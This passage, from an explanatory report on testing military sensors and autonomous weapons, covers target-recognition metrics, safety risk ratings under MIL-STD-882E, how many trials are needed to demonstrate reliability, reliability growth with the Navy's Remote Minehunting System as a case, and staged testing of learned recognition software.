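- **The false alarm rate** counts the same errors by time or area. The drone raises about five an hour, some fifty times what the requirement allows. If it searched 2,000 square kilometres, that is one for every four square kilometres.
- **Precision** is the share of reports that are right. Of the drone's 590 reports, 95 are right, or 16%.

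The probability of correct identification is the share of detected targets that the software also names correctly. If the software gives the right model for 76 of the 95 detected launchers, the probability is 80%. The figure depends on how fine a distinction the user wants. Telling a launcher from a lorry is easier than telling an enemy launcher from an allied one of the same make, so the requirement has to list the classes the software must distinguish.

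Brochures tend to report plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 95%. Software that never reported a launcher would score 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 other vehicles. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of an imaginary program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless. The guidebook also cautions against scores that combine detection and precision into one number, because they usually give the two equal weight, which commanders seldom do. It warns that using the wrong measure can do more harm than using none.

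### The trade between misses and false alarms

Recognition software usually scores each object on how closely it resembles a target, and reports it if the score passes a set threshold. With a lower threshold, the software detects more real targets but also mistakes more lorries for targets.

With the 10,000 vehicles above, a stricter threshold might cut detection from 95% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. The drone would then miss 20 launchers instead of 5, but raise about 50 false alarms instead of 495, and 62% of its reports would be right. A looser threshold might detect 99% of the launchers and wrongly report 20% of the other vehicles. The drone would then miss one launcher but raise 1,980 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of its reports would be right.

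Engineers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better sensor or better software can improve both rates, but moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The requirement therefore has to specify a single threshold. Otherwise a developer could meet the detection requirement at a loose threshold and the false positive requirement at a strict one, even though a drone can use only one threshold at a time.

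The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away can accept wasting some rounds on birds. A headquarters choosing buildings to bomb should accept many more misses, since it can look again tomorrow, while a false alarm may kill a family. Testers can measure the curve, but choosing the setting isn't up to them. The Department of Defense guidebook tells them to ask users how much each error matters and to check that the developer trained the software accordingly. If units can change the threshold after fielding, the trial has to cover the whole range they can select.

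### Why an accuracy figure doesn't travel

Most of the drone's reports are wrong, despite its low error rates, because launchers are rare. Statisticians call the share of candidate objects that are real targets the base rate, and here it is 1%. With a base rate *b*, a probability of detection *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of alerts that are right is:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

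For the drone this is 0.01 × 0.95 divided by (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 16%.

The same drone could instead fly over a forest where a rocket unit is hiding, civilians have left, and half of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers. It would correctly report 4,750 launchers and wrongly report 250 other vehicles, so 95% of its alerts would be right. Its detection rate, false positive rate and overall accuracy would be the same as before. An operator who learned to trust the software in the forest would be badly misled over the towns. The change in surroundings would probably alter the error rates too, so this comparison, which holds them constant, is generous to the software.

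To make 95% of alerts correct at a base rate of 1%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, from 5% to about 0.05%, without losing any detections. Finding rare targets among many harmless objects is much harder than an accuracy of 95% suggests. A sensor that searches a wide area where people live usually has to do this.

Precision is awkward to require in a contract because it depends partly on how many launchers an enemy places in a district, which the contractor can't control. Glenn and colleagues advise holding contractors to matters that the design can control. A contract can instead set the probability of detection and the false alarm rate for stated conditions. The military user then has to calculate the precision for each theatre, using the best available estimate of the base rate, before relying on the alerts. Trials with equal numbers of targets and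 lorries measure both kinds of error efficiently, but the precision they produce holds only for a place with the same mixture.

### Unintended engagement as a safety hazard

Recognition measures count misidentifying a lorry and misidentifying a school bus as the same error. Safety engineers weigh errors by the harm they could do, and the American military does this using a standard called MIL-STD-882E. The text dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue, lists the amended version of September 2023 as current. A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition F would follow if the services approved it, but that edition doesn't seem to have come out.

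The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of the standard, defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. An unintended engagement that hurts someone or destroys something meets this definition. Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million, and "critical", "marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level for eliminated hazards.

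The two ratings together give a risk level. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, a serious risk if it is remote, and a medium risk if it is improbable. A weapon that could kill the wrong person therefore can't rate below medium unless its designers make that impossible. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The scale doesn't distinguish between one death and a hundred, because both are catastrophic.

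The risk rating also depends on whether the probability is calculated per engagement or over the weapon's life. Suppose a gun has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unintended engagement each time it fires on a target, and engages 200 targets in its life. Its lifetime chance of at least one unintended engagement is then about 2%. On the example values in the standard's appendix, 1 in 10,000 is "remote" and 2% is "probable", so the gun is a serious risk on the per-engagement figure and a high risk on the lifetime figure. The standard describes its probability levels over the life of an item, which supports the higher rating.

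Engineers can rarely estimate how often a particular software function will go wrong, so for software the standard instead bases the amount of checking on how much control the software has and how severe a mishap could be.

| Software control category | Role of the software | Likely example | Checking required if an error could kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for a person or device to intervene in time | A drone that selects and attacks targets after losing its link | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
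| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning on which an operator must act at once | A supervised gun with enough warning time | As for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Needs another control to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | A targeting aid whose proposals analysts confirm from other sources | As for category 1, without the analysis of code |
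| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A display for planning patrols | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in any hazard | A parts catalogue | None |

Software with more autonomy needs more checking because there are fewer safeguards to stop its errors from causing harm. If software mislabels one bus in 1,000 and an independent safeguard catches nine in ten of those errors, one bus in 10,000 is mislabelled without being caught. Without the safeguard, the rate is one in 1,000. If a programme skips the checking required for the most critical software, the standard treats the result as a high risk.

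These category names don't match the directive's. A supervised gun is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its software could be in category 1 or 2, depending on whether the crew has time to stop it, so a stop button alone doesn't put it in category 2. A targeting aid can also belong in a more serious category than its makers expect. If the analysts who confirm its proposals see only the video that misled the software, their check isn't independent, and category 3 is hard to justify.

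The standard also ranks remedies. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safeguards, warning devices and, last, procedures and training. Under the standard, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for hazards that could kill. For example, a lock that stops the gun firing towards a village is an engineered safeguard, while telling an operator to watch the screen carefully is a procedure.

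All this is hard to apply to learned software. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for acquisition staff, states that safety engineers must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. But a speaker in a 2023 NDIA briefing noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. Analysing the code, the most demanding check on the list, reveals little about software whose behaviour comes from millions of learned values.

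The definition of an unintended engagement also has a gap. If an operator approves a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a launcher, a programme could argue that the engagement was intended because the operator meant to hit the object on the screen. The scoring rules should define intent by what the object really is, because otherwise every error that a person approved would go uncounted.

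### Better than what?

The remaining choice is the benchmark. Some people would accept an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than humans do, so the threshold would be the error rate of human crews on the same task. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened, tired and angry.

That rate is hard to establish. The Department of Defense guidebook gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement that testers struggle with, because it doesn't specify whether to compare against the best person or the average one, or against peak or typical performance. If the average crew mistakes 4% of lorries for launchers, the best crew 1% and the software 2%, the software passes against the average crew but fails against the best. People's performance also varies from day to day, while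 software can be steady for weeks and then fail because of a small change in the scene.

Comparing the weapon with the one it would replace looks more practical, since the older weapon already has a test record. Senators Coons and Reed take roughly this approach in their bill's exception for unmonitored weapons. However, if the older weapon performs poorly, the threshold is easy to meet. The older weapon may also have had an easier task, since a missile has little opportunity to select the wrong target when its crew has already chosen one.

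An absolute limit avoids both problems. The safety standard comes closest to setting one, because its risk levels don't depend on how well a person or an older weapon would perform. But a fixed limit could exclude a weapon that would kill fewer bystanders than the one in service. Showing that a weapon meets a very low limit may also take more trials than any programme can run. Human Rights Watch would presumably reject all three benchmarks, since it objects to attacks without meaningful human control, whatever the error rate.

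For mission performance, a comparison with the present weapon seems good enough, provided that both face the same trial. The case for an absolute limit is stronger for unintended engagements, because comparing error rates ignores how many targets a system checks. A crew that checks 500 lorries a day and gets 4% wrong makes 20 mistakes, while software that checks 5,000 and gets 2% wrong makes 100. The software's error rate is half the crew's, but it puts five times as many lorry drivers at risk. A limit on the expected number of unintended engagements per month of operations would catch this, while a limit per engagement would not.

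## Working out how many trials are needed

Once the requirement contains a number, the programme has to work out how many trials would show that the system meets it. Luck affects the results, so reaching the number in the trial isn't enough. The invented drone trial above required 90 successes from 100 objects. A drone with a true success rate of 90% would fail it about 42% of the time, while one with a true rate of 85% would pass about 10% of the time. If testers want no more than a 10% chance of passing a drone that falls short of 90%, they have to require 95 successes out of 100.

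### Trials with no failures

The simplest test plan allows no failures. Suppose that a system works with probability *R* in each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of success in another. The chance that the system works in all *n* trials is then *R*ⁿ. If *R* is 90%, that chance is 90% for one trial, 81% for two and just under 10% for 22. A system that gets through 22 trials without failing is therefore either at least 90% reliable or had less than a one in ten chance of doing so.

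Testers would describe this as showing 90% reliability at 90% confidence. For a confidence level *C*, they need the smallest *n* for which *R*ⁿ is no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up

| Reliability to show | Failure-free trials at 90% confidence | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
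| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, uses the 22-trial case as an easy-to-remember example, and the `reliability` software library gives the same 2,995 trials for the hardest case. Each step in required reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of trials by about ten, because the failures that testers must rule out become ten times rarer. Moving from 90% to 95% confidence adds only about 30% more trials.

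The confidence level describes how the test procedure would perform if testers repeated it many times, as Chen (2023) explains in slides for a NASA electronics workshop. It is easily misread as the chance that this particular system is good. Suppose that contractors submit 100 designs for the 59-trial test, of which 10 are 99.9% reliable and 90 fall just short of 95%. About 9 of the good designs pass, but so do about 4 of the bad ones. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore below the requirement, even though each bad design had less than a 5% chance of passing, as 95% confidence requires.

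The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets no standard confidence level. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* leaves each programme to justify the risks it accepts. A programme could reasonably accept more risk for a camera whose faults are obvious to its operator than for a gun's fire control.

### Accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one

The confidence level limits only the chance of accepting a bad system, which engineers call the consumer's risk. The chance of rejecting a good one is the producer's risk, and the zero-failure test makes it large. A system with a true reliability of 97% exceeds the 95% requirement, but it gets through 59 trials without a failure only about 17% of the time (0.97⁵⁹). A system would need a true reliability of about 99.8% to have a 90% chance of passing.

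Allowing a failure helps but requires more trials. If a plan has 93 trials and allows one failure, a system that is 95% reliable has a probability of 0.95⁹³ of passing with no failures and 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² of passing with exactly one. Its total chance of passing is therefore 5%, so the plan gives the same 95% confidence as 59 trials with no failures allowed.

| True reliability | Chance of passing 59 trials, no failures allowed | Chance of passing 93 trials, one allowed | Chance of passing 124 trials, two allowed |
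|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 97% | 17% | 23% | 28% |
| 99% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 99.8% | 89% | 98% | Over 99% |

A graph of these figures is called an operating characteristic curve, and DOT&E wants one in the test plan for each reliability trial. The gain for the 97% system is small. It would need roughly 600 trials to have an 80% chance of passing while the consumer's risk is held to 5%. Testers can lower one risk by accepting more of the other, or reduce both by testing more, but removing both would take an infinitely long test, as SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British defence manual, points out.

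A programme that can run only 59 trials therefore has to build a system much better than the requirement, accept a large chance of failing the test, or ask for less confidence. The zero-failure plan also needs clear scoring rules, because the scoring of a single doubtful event can decide the whole test.

### Sensors that run for hours

Counting trials suits a missile, which flies once. A radar or sonar runs for hours, so engineers usually measure its reliability by mean time between failures, which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. If failures come at a constant average rate, the chance of running for a time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/θ), where θ is the mean time between failures. DOT&E's guidance gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission, which requires a mean of 62.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, a sensor with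 a mean of 75 hours has only a 37% chance of running for 75 hours without a failure.

The zero-failure rule also applies here. The test must be long enough that a sensor with exactly the required mean, θ, would have only a 10% chance of finishing it without a failure. Setting e^(−*T*/θ) equal to 0.1 gives a test length of *T* = 2.3θ. To show with 90% confidence that it meets a requirement of 75 hours, a sensor must therefore run for about 173 hours without a failure. If one failure is allowed, the test must last 3.9 times the required value, or about 292 hours. As before, good systems can fail the test. A sensor with a true mean of 150 hours, twice the requirement, would pass the 173-hour test only 32% of the time.

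Chen's version of the formula multiplies the number of units by the hours each one runs, so ten sensors running for 17.3 hours each count the same as one running for 173. The two tests are equivalent only if the failure rate stays constant. If a bearing wears out after 50 hours, the ten short runs will never reveal it. Samaniego and Chong (1999), in *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, list several other failure patterns that analysts can assume, and analysts usually choose one before the analysis. Testers should run at least some units for as long as a crew would.

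These formulas can be applied to the US Navy's Remote Minehunting System, an uncrewed diesel craft that travelled mostly below the surface and towed a sonar to look for mines. Defense News' *Official minehunting system shows no improvement* (2015) reported that the Navy's threshold was 75 hours between failures serious enough to affect a mission. In its report for fiscal 2015, DOT&E counted 31 such failures in 568.1 hours, a mean of 18.3 hours. The 80% confidence interval ran from 14.4 to 23.6 hours, so even the upper bound was under a third of the threshold. For example, a system that met the threshold would have had an 85% chance of finishing a 12-hour mission without such a failure, compared with 52% for a system with a mean of 18.3 hours.

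In the ship trial that supplied almost half of those hours, four craft together completed about five hours of minehunting a week, and support boats had to tow one to port for every 16 hours of minehunting. An Army drone was even less reliable. DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) put its mean time between system aborts at 1.5 hours, less than a tenth of the requirement, and estimated that the Army would need 129 spare aircraft to compensate.

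Other programmes have tested too little to show whether their systems are reliable. Twenty hours without a failure shows, at 90% confidence, only that the mean time between failures is at least about 9 hours. In 2020 DOT&E judged that the Navy's uncrewed minesweeping craft hadn't run for long enough to show whether it could meet its reliability requirement. Two years later, DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* rated the craft unsuitable for operations and found that, when operated from a ship, it was ready for use only 29% of the time. The Navy had nevertheless declared it ready for initial service in July 2022. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, which covers fiscal 2025, still rates the craft unsuitable. It also finds too little data to reassess the reliability of two helicopter-borne mine systems that the Navy put into service in fiscal 2016 without full operational tests.

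### Reliability growth

An early prototype seldom meets its reliability requirement and isn't expected to. Engineers run it until it fails, find the cause, change the design and run it again. DAU tells programmes to include measures in their test plan that support a reliability growth plan. Because the design keeps changing during testing, dividing total operating hours by total failures understates the reliability of the latest version.

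The Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the Army analysis office where he worked, corrects for this. It assumes that the expected number of failures by test time *t* is:

*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β

Here λ sets the scale and β shows the trend. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant. If β is below 1, the rate falls as testing goes on, so the system is improving. If β is above 1, the rate rises and the system is getting worse. The failure rate at time *t* is the slope of this curve, λβ*t*^(β−1). The current mean time between failures is one divided by that rate, which equals the cumulative mean divided by β.

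Suppose a sensor fails 30 times in 1,000 hours and β is 0.6. The cumulative mean is 1,000 / 30, or about 33 hours. The current mean is 33 / 0.6, or about 56 hours. The model implies about 20 failures in the first 500 hours and 10 in the second, which engineers can easily check against the log. They can also plot the failures on logarithmic scales and see whether they follow a straight line. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* includes these graphs, called Duane plots, among its methods.

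On the same curve, the sensor will reach a current mean of 75 hours after about 2,100 hours of testing if the fixes keep working at the same pace. But the estimate of 56 hours comes from only 30 failures, and its lower limit at 90% confidence is around 40 hours. The forecast also assumes that the engineers haven't already fixed the easy faults. A programme still has to freeze the design and run a demonstration test on it, because the growth curve partly reflects how well the engineers have been working.

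The minehunting craft shows how badly a reliability growth programme can mislead. The Navy's method was conventional. The Department of Defense's *RMS December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), an acquisition report on the programme, describes correcting known faults through testing while also designing for reliability. A year later, *RMS December 2013 SAR* reported that the vehicle had averaged 213.7 hours between failures over 855 hours of operation. The Navy cancelled the third phase of the growth programme as unnecessary.

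Those figures imply four failures. The lower limit at 90% confidence is about 107 hours, well above 75, so a poor vehicle is unlikely to have done this well by chance. But DOT&E found that the Navy had counted time spent analysing data after missions, when the vehicle wasn't running, and had left out several critical failures. The contractor had also tested from shore in benign conditions. DOT&E judged the result too high by at least a factor of two.

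In further tests that autumn, the Navy estimated 192.5 hours and DOT&E estimated 31.3 from the same events. DOT&E's report a year later gave 34.6 hours for early testing of the next version, and the figure fell to 22.7 after the ship trials. By August 2015 the Navy's estimate had fallen to 39 hours, below the 44.4 it had calculated before the growth programme began. DOT&E concluded that reliability had levelled off nearly a decade earlier. A confidence limit accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for generous counting of operating hours or tests run in calm seas.

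### What environmental qualification adds

Ordinary trials may never include the hottest weather or the roughest roads, so environmental qualification deliberately exposes a few units to such extremes, usually in a laboratory. The main American standard for climate and mechanical stress is MIL-STD-810H (2019, amended 2022). MIL-STD-461G (2015) covers electromagnetic interference for individual pieces of equipment, and MIL-STD-464D (2020) covers it for a complete system. NATO's agreement on environmental testing is STANAG 4370. Programme staff should check for later revisions before writing any of these standards into a contract.

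| Condition | How it could affect a sensor or weapon | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | An infrared camera's picture gets noisier, or the processor slows down to stay cool | MIL-STD-810H |
| Vibration | The picture blurs or a connector works loose | MIL-STD-810H |
| Shock | The camera shifts on its mount and no longer lines up with the gun | MIL-STD-810H |
| Electromagnetic interference | A nearby radar corrupts the data or restarts the computer | MIL-STD-461G and MIL-STD-464D |

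Testers should also show a targeting system known scenes while it is hot or shaking, and compare its labels with those it gave on the bench, because a slightly blurred image might cause it to label a tractor as a tank.

Qualification tests prove little statistically. If all three units tested pass, testers can be 90% confident only that at least 46% of all such units would. The engineering evidence is stronger, because testers can apply more stress than the system will meet in service, and engineers understand how metal and solder fail. Recognition software cannot be tested with an equivalent margin, because nobody knows how to make a test scene 20% harder than those in war and infer from success that the software will handle ordinary scenes safely.

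### Why image counts mislead

Software testers can collect images far faster than anyone can fly missions, but ten thousand correct labels are weaker evidence than they appear. All the images from one flight share the same light, weather and camera settings, and often the same few vehicles, so if the software recognises a lorry in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next.

Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ. At 0, two results from the same flight are no more alike than two from different flights, and at 1 the first frame of each flight settles all the rest. If each flight gives *m* frames and there are *N* frames in all, the number of independent trials they are worth is:

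effective trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

A test might collect 10,000 frames from 20 flights, with 500 frames per flight and a correlation of only 0.1 between frames from the same flight. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1, or 50.9, so the 10,000 frames provide about as much information as 196 independent trials. If the software made no errors, a calculation that treated every frame as independent would put its error rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence. With 196 trials, the limit is about 1.5%, roughly fifty times higher.

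Taking more pictures on the same flights hardly helps. Even a million frames from those 20 flights would count as no more than 200 independent trials, because each flight can contribute at most 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Spreading the original 10,000 frames over 100 flights would make them count as about 917. The test budget should therefore go toward adding flights and making them differ from one another.

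The formula is an approximation, and testers can estimate ρ only from results that contain some errors. If the software made no errors, the data can't show how they cluster, and the cautious choice is to count each flight as one trial. Twenty flights without an error would then fall just short of the 22 trials needed to show 90% reliability at 90% confidence.

Trials can cluster by place as well as by flight. In the trials of Knifefish, an uncrewed undersea vehicle that hunts mines, Navy operators completed six missions in each of two areas, according to DOT&E, so the testers sampled only two areas, however many objects the sonar passed. DOT&E also criticized the developers for training and tuning the classification software in similar places, Inside Defense reported. More missions in the same areas would therefore have added little information.

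Showing 95% reliability at 95% confidence separately in each of the drone's 32 combinations of conditions would take 1,888 failure-free trials. If testers spread 59 trials across these combinations, they test most of them at most twice and learn only the drone's average reliability. That average would still be 97% if the drone were 99% reliable in 31 combinations but 40% reliable at night in the rain over a town with decoys and jamming. Testers can model how each condition affects the results, so that trials in one combination help estimate reliability in the others, but this works only if the effects of the conditions combine in a fairly regular way.

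There is little reason to expect learned software to perform as well in untested conditions as it did in trials. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when a system has black-box components, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data.

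### Ways to need fewer live trials

Testers can reduce the number of new trials they need by counting evidence that already exists. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which expresses in probabilities what the testers believe about the system's reliability before the test, and update it with the results. If the testers start by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, they need 58 failure-free trials to reach a 95% probability that the reliability is above 95%. If they already have 40 failure-free trials from development, they need only 18 more when they count those trials in full, or 38 more when they give them half weight. The weight is a judgement about how closely development resembled operations, and in this example it can change the number of live trials needed by up to 40.

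A Bayesian plan can require much less driving than a classical one. In the example in DOT&E's guidance, with one failure allowed, the Bayesian plan takes 2,940 miles and the classical plan takes 7,780. The classical distances are consistent with a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures. If that is the requirement, a vehicle that averages only 1,000 miles between failures would pass the shorter test about 21% of the time and the longer one less than 1% of the time. The shorter test is safe only if earlier evidence has already made such a poor vehicle very unlikely.

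DOT&E therefore tells programmes to score earlier failures by the same rules as operational ones and to account for the conditions of each test, rather than average all their data together. For the minehunting craft, adding the Navy's 855 hours and four failures to the later 568.1 hours and 25 vehicle failures would give a misleading mean of 49 hours between failures, more than twice what the later tests found.

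Simulation can provide even more trials, since a computer can run a million engagements overnight. Before testers can rely on a model, an official has to accredit it, which means accepting it as good enough for a stated purpose. DAU expects the test plan to explain how this will happen. If accreditation fails, the simulation results can become unusable. In the assessment of LTAMDS, the Army's new air and missile defence radar, DOT&E ruled that the accreditation was not valid, so the assessment gave no insight into how well the radar would work against tactical ballistic missiles.

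A million simulated runs give a precise error rate only for the simulation. Suppose that real sun glare causes a wrong label once in 200 engagements and the simulation leaves glare out. No number of simulated runs will reveal the error. Testers would need 598 live trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which may be more trials than the simulation was meant to save. Simulation seems most useful for finding the conditions in which a system does badly, so that the programme can run its few live trials in those conditions.

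Testers can also use a sequential test, which updates a running score after each trial and ends when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. Suppose they want a 95% chance of rejecting a system that is 95% reliable and a 90% chance of accepting one that is 99% reliable. A fixed plan needs 153 trials and allows up to three failures. Under a sequential plan, they accept the system after 71 trials without a failure, and each failure adds about 40 trials to that number. Two failures in the first 25 trials end the test with a rejection. On average, the sequential plan takes about 100 trials for the 99% system and 50 for the 95% one.

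The saving depends on independent trials in a representative order. If the range runs its daytime flights first, the drone may pass before it has flown at night. Testers must also fix the stopping rule in advance. If a programme repeats the 59-trial test up to ten times until it gets a run with no failures, a system that remains only 95% reliable has about a 39% chance of passing, and the programme would then report 95% confidence in it. Sequential tests are also hard to schedule because nobody knows how many days of range time to book.

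### Very rare errors

Unintended engagements should be far rarer than sonar failures, which makes it impractical to verify their rate through live trials. If *n* trials produce no unintended engagement, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 engagements with no unintended ones, or more than four years of testing at twenty engagements a day. If one unintended engagement occurs, the total rises to about 47,000. For one in a million, the safety standard's limit for an improbable hazard, the programme would need about three million engagements. A developer who retrains the software every few months would change it before the trials were complete.

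A more affordable trial might have 300 engagements, though few programmes could pay for even that many. If none of them goes wrong, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of unintended engagements is below about 1%. But that doesn't rule out a rate close to 1%, and a gun with a 1% rate that engages 200 targets in its life has an 87% chance of at least one unintended engagement.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by dividing the event into parts. An unintended engagement might require a wrong label and then a safeguard that fails to catch it. Showing that each failure happens less than once in 100 opportunities takes 299 trials, or 598 for both. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the unintended engagement. The confidence that both limits hold drops to about 90%, which is a small drawback compared with having to run 30,000 engagements.

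Multiplying the two failure rates is right only if the safeguard does as well on mislabelled objects as it did in its own trials. If it uses the same camera and misses half of the software's mistakes, the combined rate is 1 in 200. Testers therefore have to try the safeguard on objects the software actually mislabelled, and good recognition software will have mislabelled few.

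## Testing target recognition and autonomy software

If a gun mount works at 0°C and at 40°C, engineers can expect it to work at 20°C, because they know how steel and grease behave in between. Nobody has a comparable theory for software that has learned to recognise vehicles from photographs. It might recognise a tank at noon and at dusk but miss it at four o'clock, when the shadow of a tree falls across the turret. Testers therefore need to find the conditions in which the software fails, as well as measure its overall success rate.

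### Why learned software is hard to sample

Programmers write ordinary software as rules, which testers can compare with a specification. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems treats AI built from such rules as just software, which standard methods can test. In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples and correct its mistakes until it forms its own procedure. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of adjustable values, and testers can seldom tell what any one of them does.

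Such a model has no complete specification, because nobody can fully define what a lorry looks like. The training pictures serve as the definition, and the model may learn the wrong pattern from them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a hypothetical self-driving vehicle that stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red, regardless of shape. The vehicle would pass a test on a track by stopping at every stop sign, but in a district of red barns it would wrongly stop at one barn after another. Software with an average error rate of 1% can still be wrong nearly every time in a particular place.

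*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) states that small changes in an image can also produce chaotic changes in the output, and that usually no formal theory rules them out. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that the same training data can produce different models in different runs. Each trained model therefore needs its own tests, even if another model trained on the same data has already been tested.

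A model's confidence score is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Many classifiers convert raw scores into percentages that add up to 100, even if the object belongs to none of the classes they were trained on. Suppose a model trained to recognise only launchers, lorries and tractors is shown a crane. If the raw scores are 4, 0 and 0, the usual formula gives the launcher a share of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁰), or 96%. This means only that the model scored the crane much higher as a launcher than as a lorry or a tractor. But an operator who sees "launcher, 96%" on a screen would reasonably think there is a 96% chance that the object is a launcher.

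### From stored images to troops in the field

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to start with one component, such as the recognition software and its camera, and work up to the whole system. Cheap tests can cover huge numbers of situations because they simplify each one, while realistic tests are slow and cover few. Testers should therefore use the results of each stage to choose the conditions for the next. They learn little from scenes where they already know the software will fail or easily succeed, so they should save the realistic tests for scenes where the outcome is uncertain.

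Testing begins with held-out data, which are labelled images that the developers kept out of training. They show whether the model has learned something general or has memorised its examples. Once people have labelled the images, a test may take only hours. The score will be too high if the held-out images closely resemble the training ones. The Department of Defense's manual requires an independent test set that shares no "common instance" with the developers' data, but two video frames taken a second apart are arguably different instances. Holding back whole flights or whole districts is safer. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, testers can't use those images to show that the software's error rate is below 3%.

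The manual also allows synthetic images in the independent set, but these are useful for testing recognition only if they show targets accurately. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used image generators to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles. The editing enlarged the gun barrel on some vehicles and removed it from others, so the researchers filtered out faulty pictures.

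Testers next break the results down by condition, such as light, range or weather, since a good average can hide very poor results at night. This takes more labelled examples than a single score because each condition needs enough of its own, and rare conditions have few. Testers can make more by adding artificial rain or blur to daytime images. But real rain also darkens the road, puts drops on the lens and makes drivers switch on their headlights, so the artificial images may be too easy a test.

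Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the drone's real processor while a test bench feeds it recorded or simulated camera signals. This shows whether a model that works on an office computer also runs fast enough on the drone. Developers often compress a model to fit a small processor, and the manual tells testers to consider how compression affects performance. The overall score can hide changes, since 100 new errors and 100 new successes cancel out, so testers should compare the original and compressed models' labels image by image. The bench needs real equipment and access to the contractor's interfaces, which the programme has to write into the contract. Because the bench supplies clean signals, it can miss faults in the lens, the mount or the radio link.

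Simulation comes next because, unlike stored images, it can reproduce how the software's actions change what its sensors pick up. A drone that turns towards a suspected launcher, for example, changes its own next view. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests that fast simulators could examine trillions of scenarios. They are expensive to build but cheap to run again. The guidebook recommends government-owned simulators, so that the developer doesn't control the test, and advises running the system's actual software in them where practical. It warns that some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so speeding up the simulation makes it less realistic.

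Testers check a simulation by flying some of its scenarios for real, and they need to compare the spread of results as well as the average. In an invented example, a drone recognises launchers at an average of 2 kilometres in both the simulation and the live flights. The simulated distances range from 1.8 to 2.2 kilometres, while the live ones range from 0.5 to 3.5. The simulation therefore did not predict any of the flights on which the drone recognised the launcher too late. According to the guidebook, disagreement between live and simulated results usually comes from a flaw in the simulation's assumptions, which testers should correct before rerunning the affected simulations.

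An instrumented range exposes the software to real light, dust and vibration. Satellite receivers record each vehicle's position, so testers can score the software's reports against the true locations. The first flights can use a stand-in aircraft to save money and reduce danger. The guidebook describes a progression from simulated physics to small drones and then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A. Testers can also feed simulated targets to a real aircraft in flight. However, ranges are expensive and less cluttered than most real settings. The same few vehicles tend to appear on the same tracks, and there may be no farm traffic. Software that was never tested on a combine harvester could still report one as a launcher when deployed.

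In operational testing, typical troops use the finished system in realistic exercises. Only this stage shows whether the system helps a real unit do its job, including whether its operators notice when it goes wrong. It is the slowest and most expensive stage, and it covers the fewest situations. Its results can mislead because safety rules restrict what the mock enemy may do and an exercise usually happens in one place and one season. A good result is strong evidence about that place and season, but testers need the earlier stages to judge how far it applies to other conditions.

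### Choosing which conditions to combine

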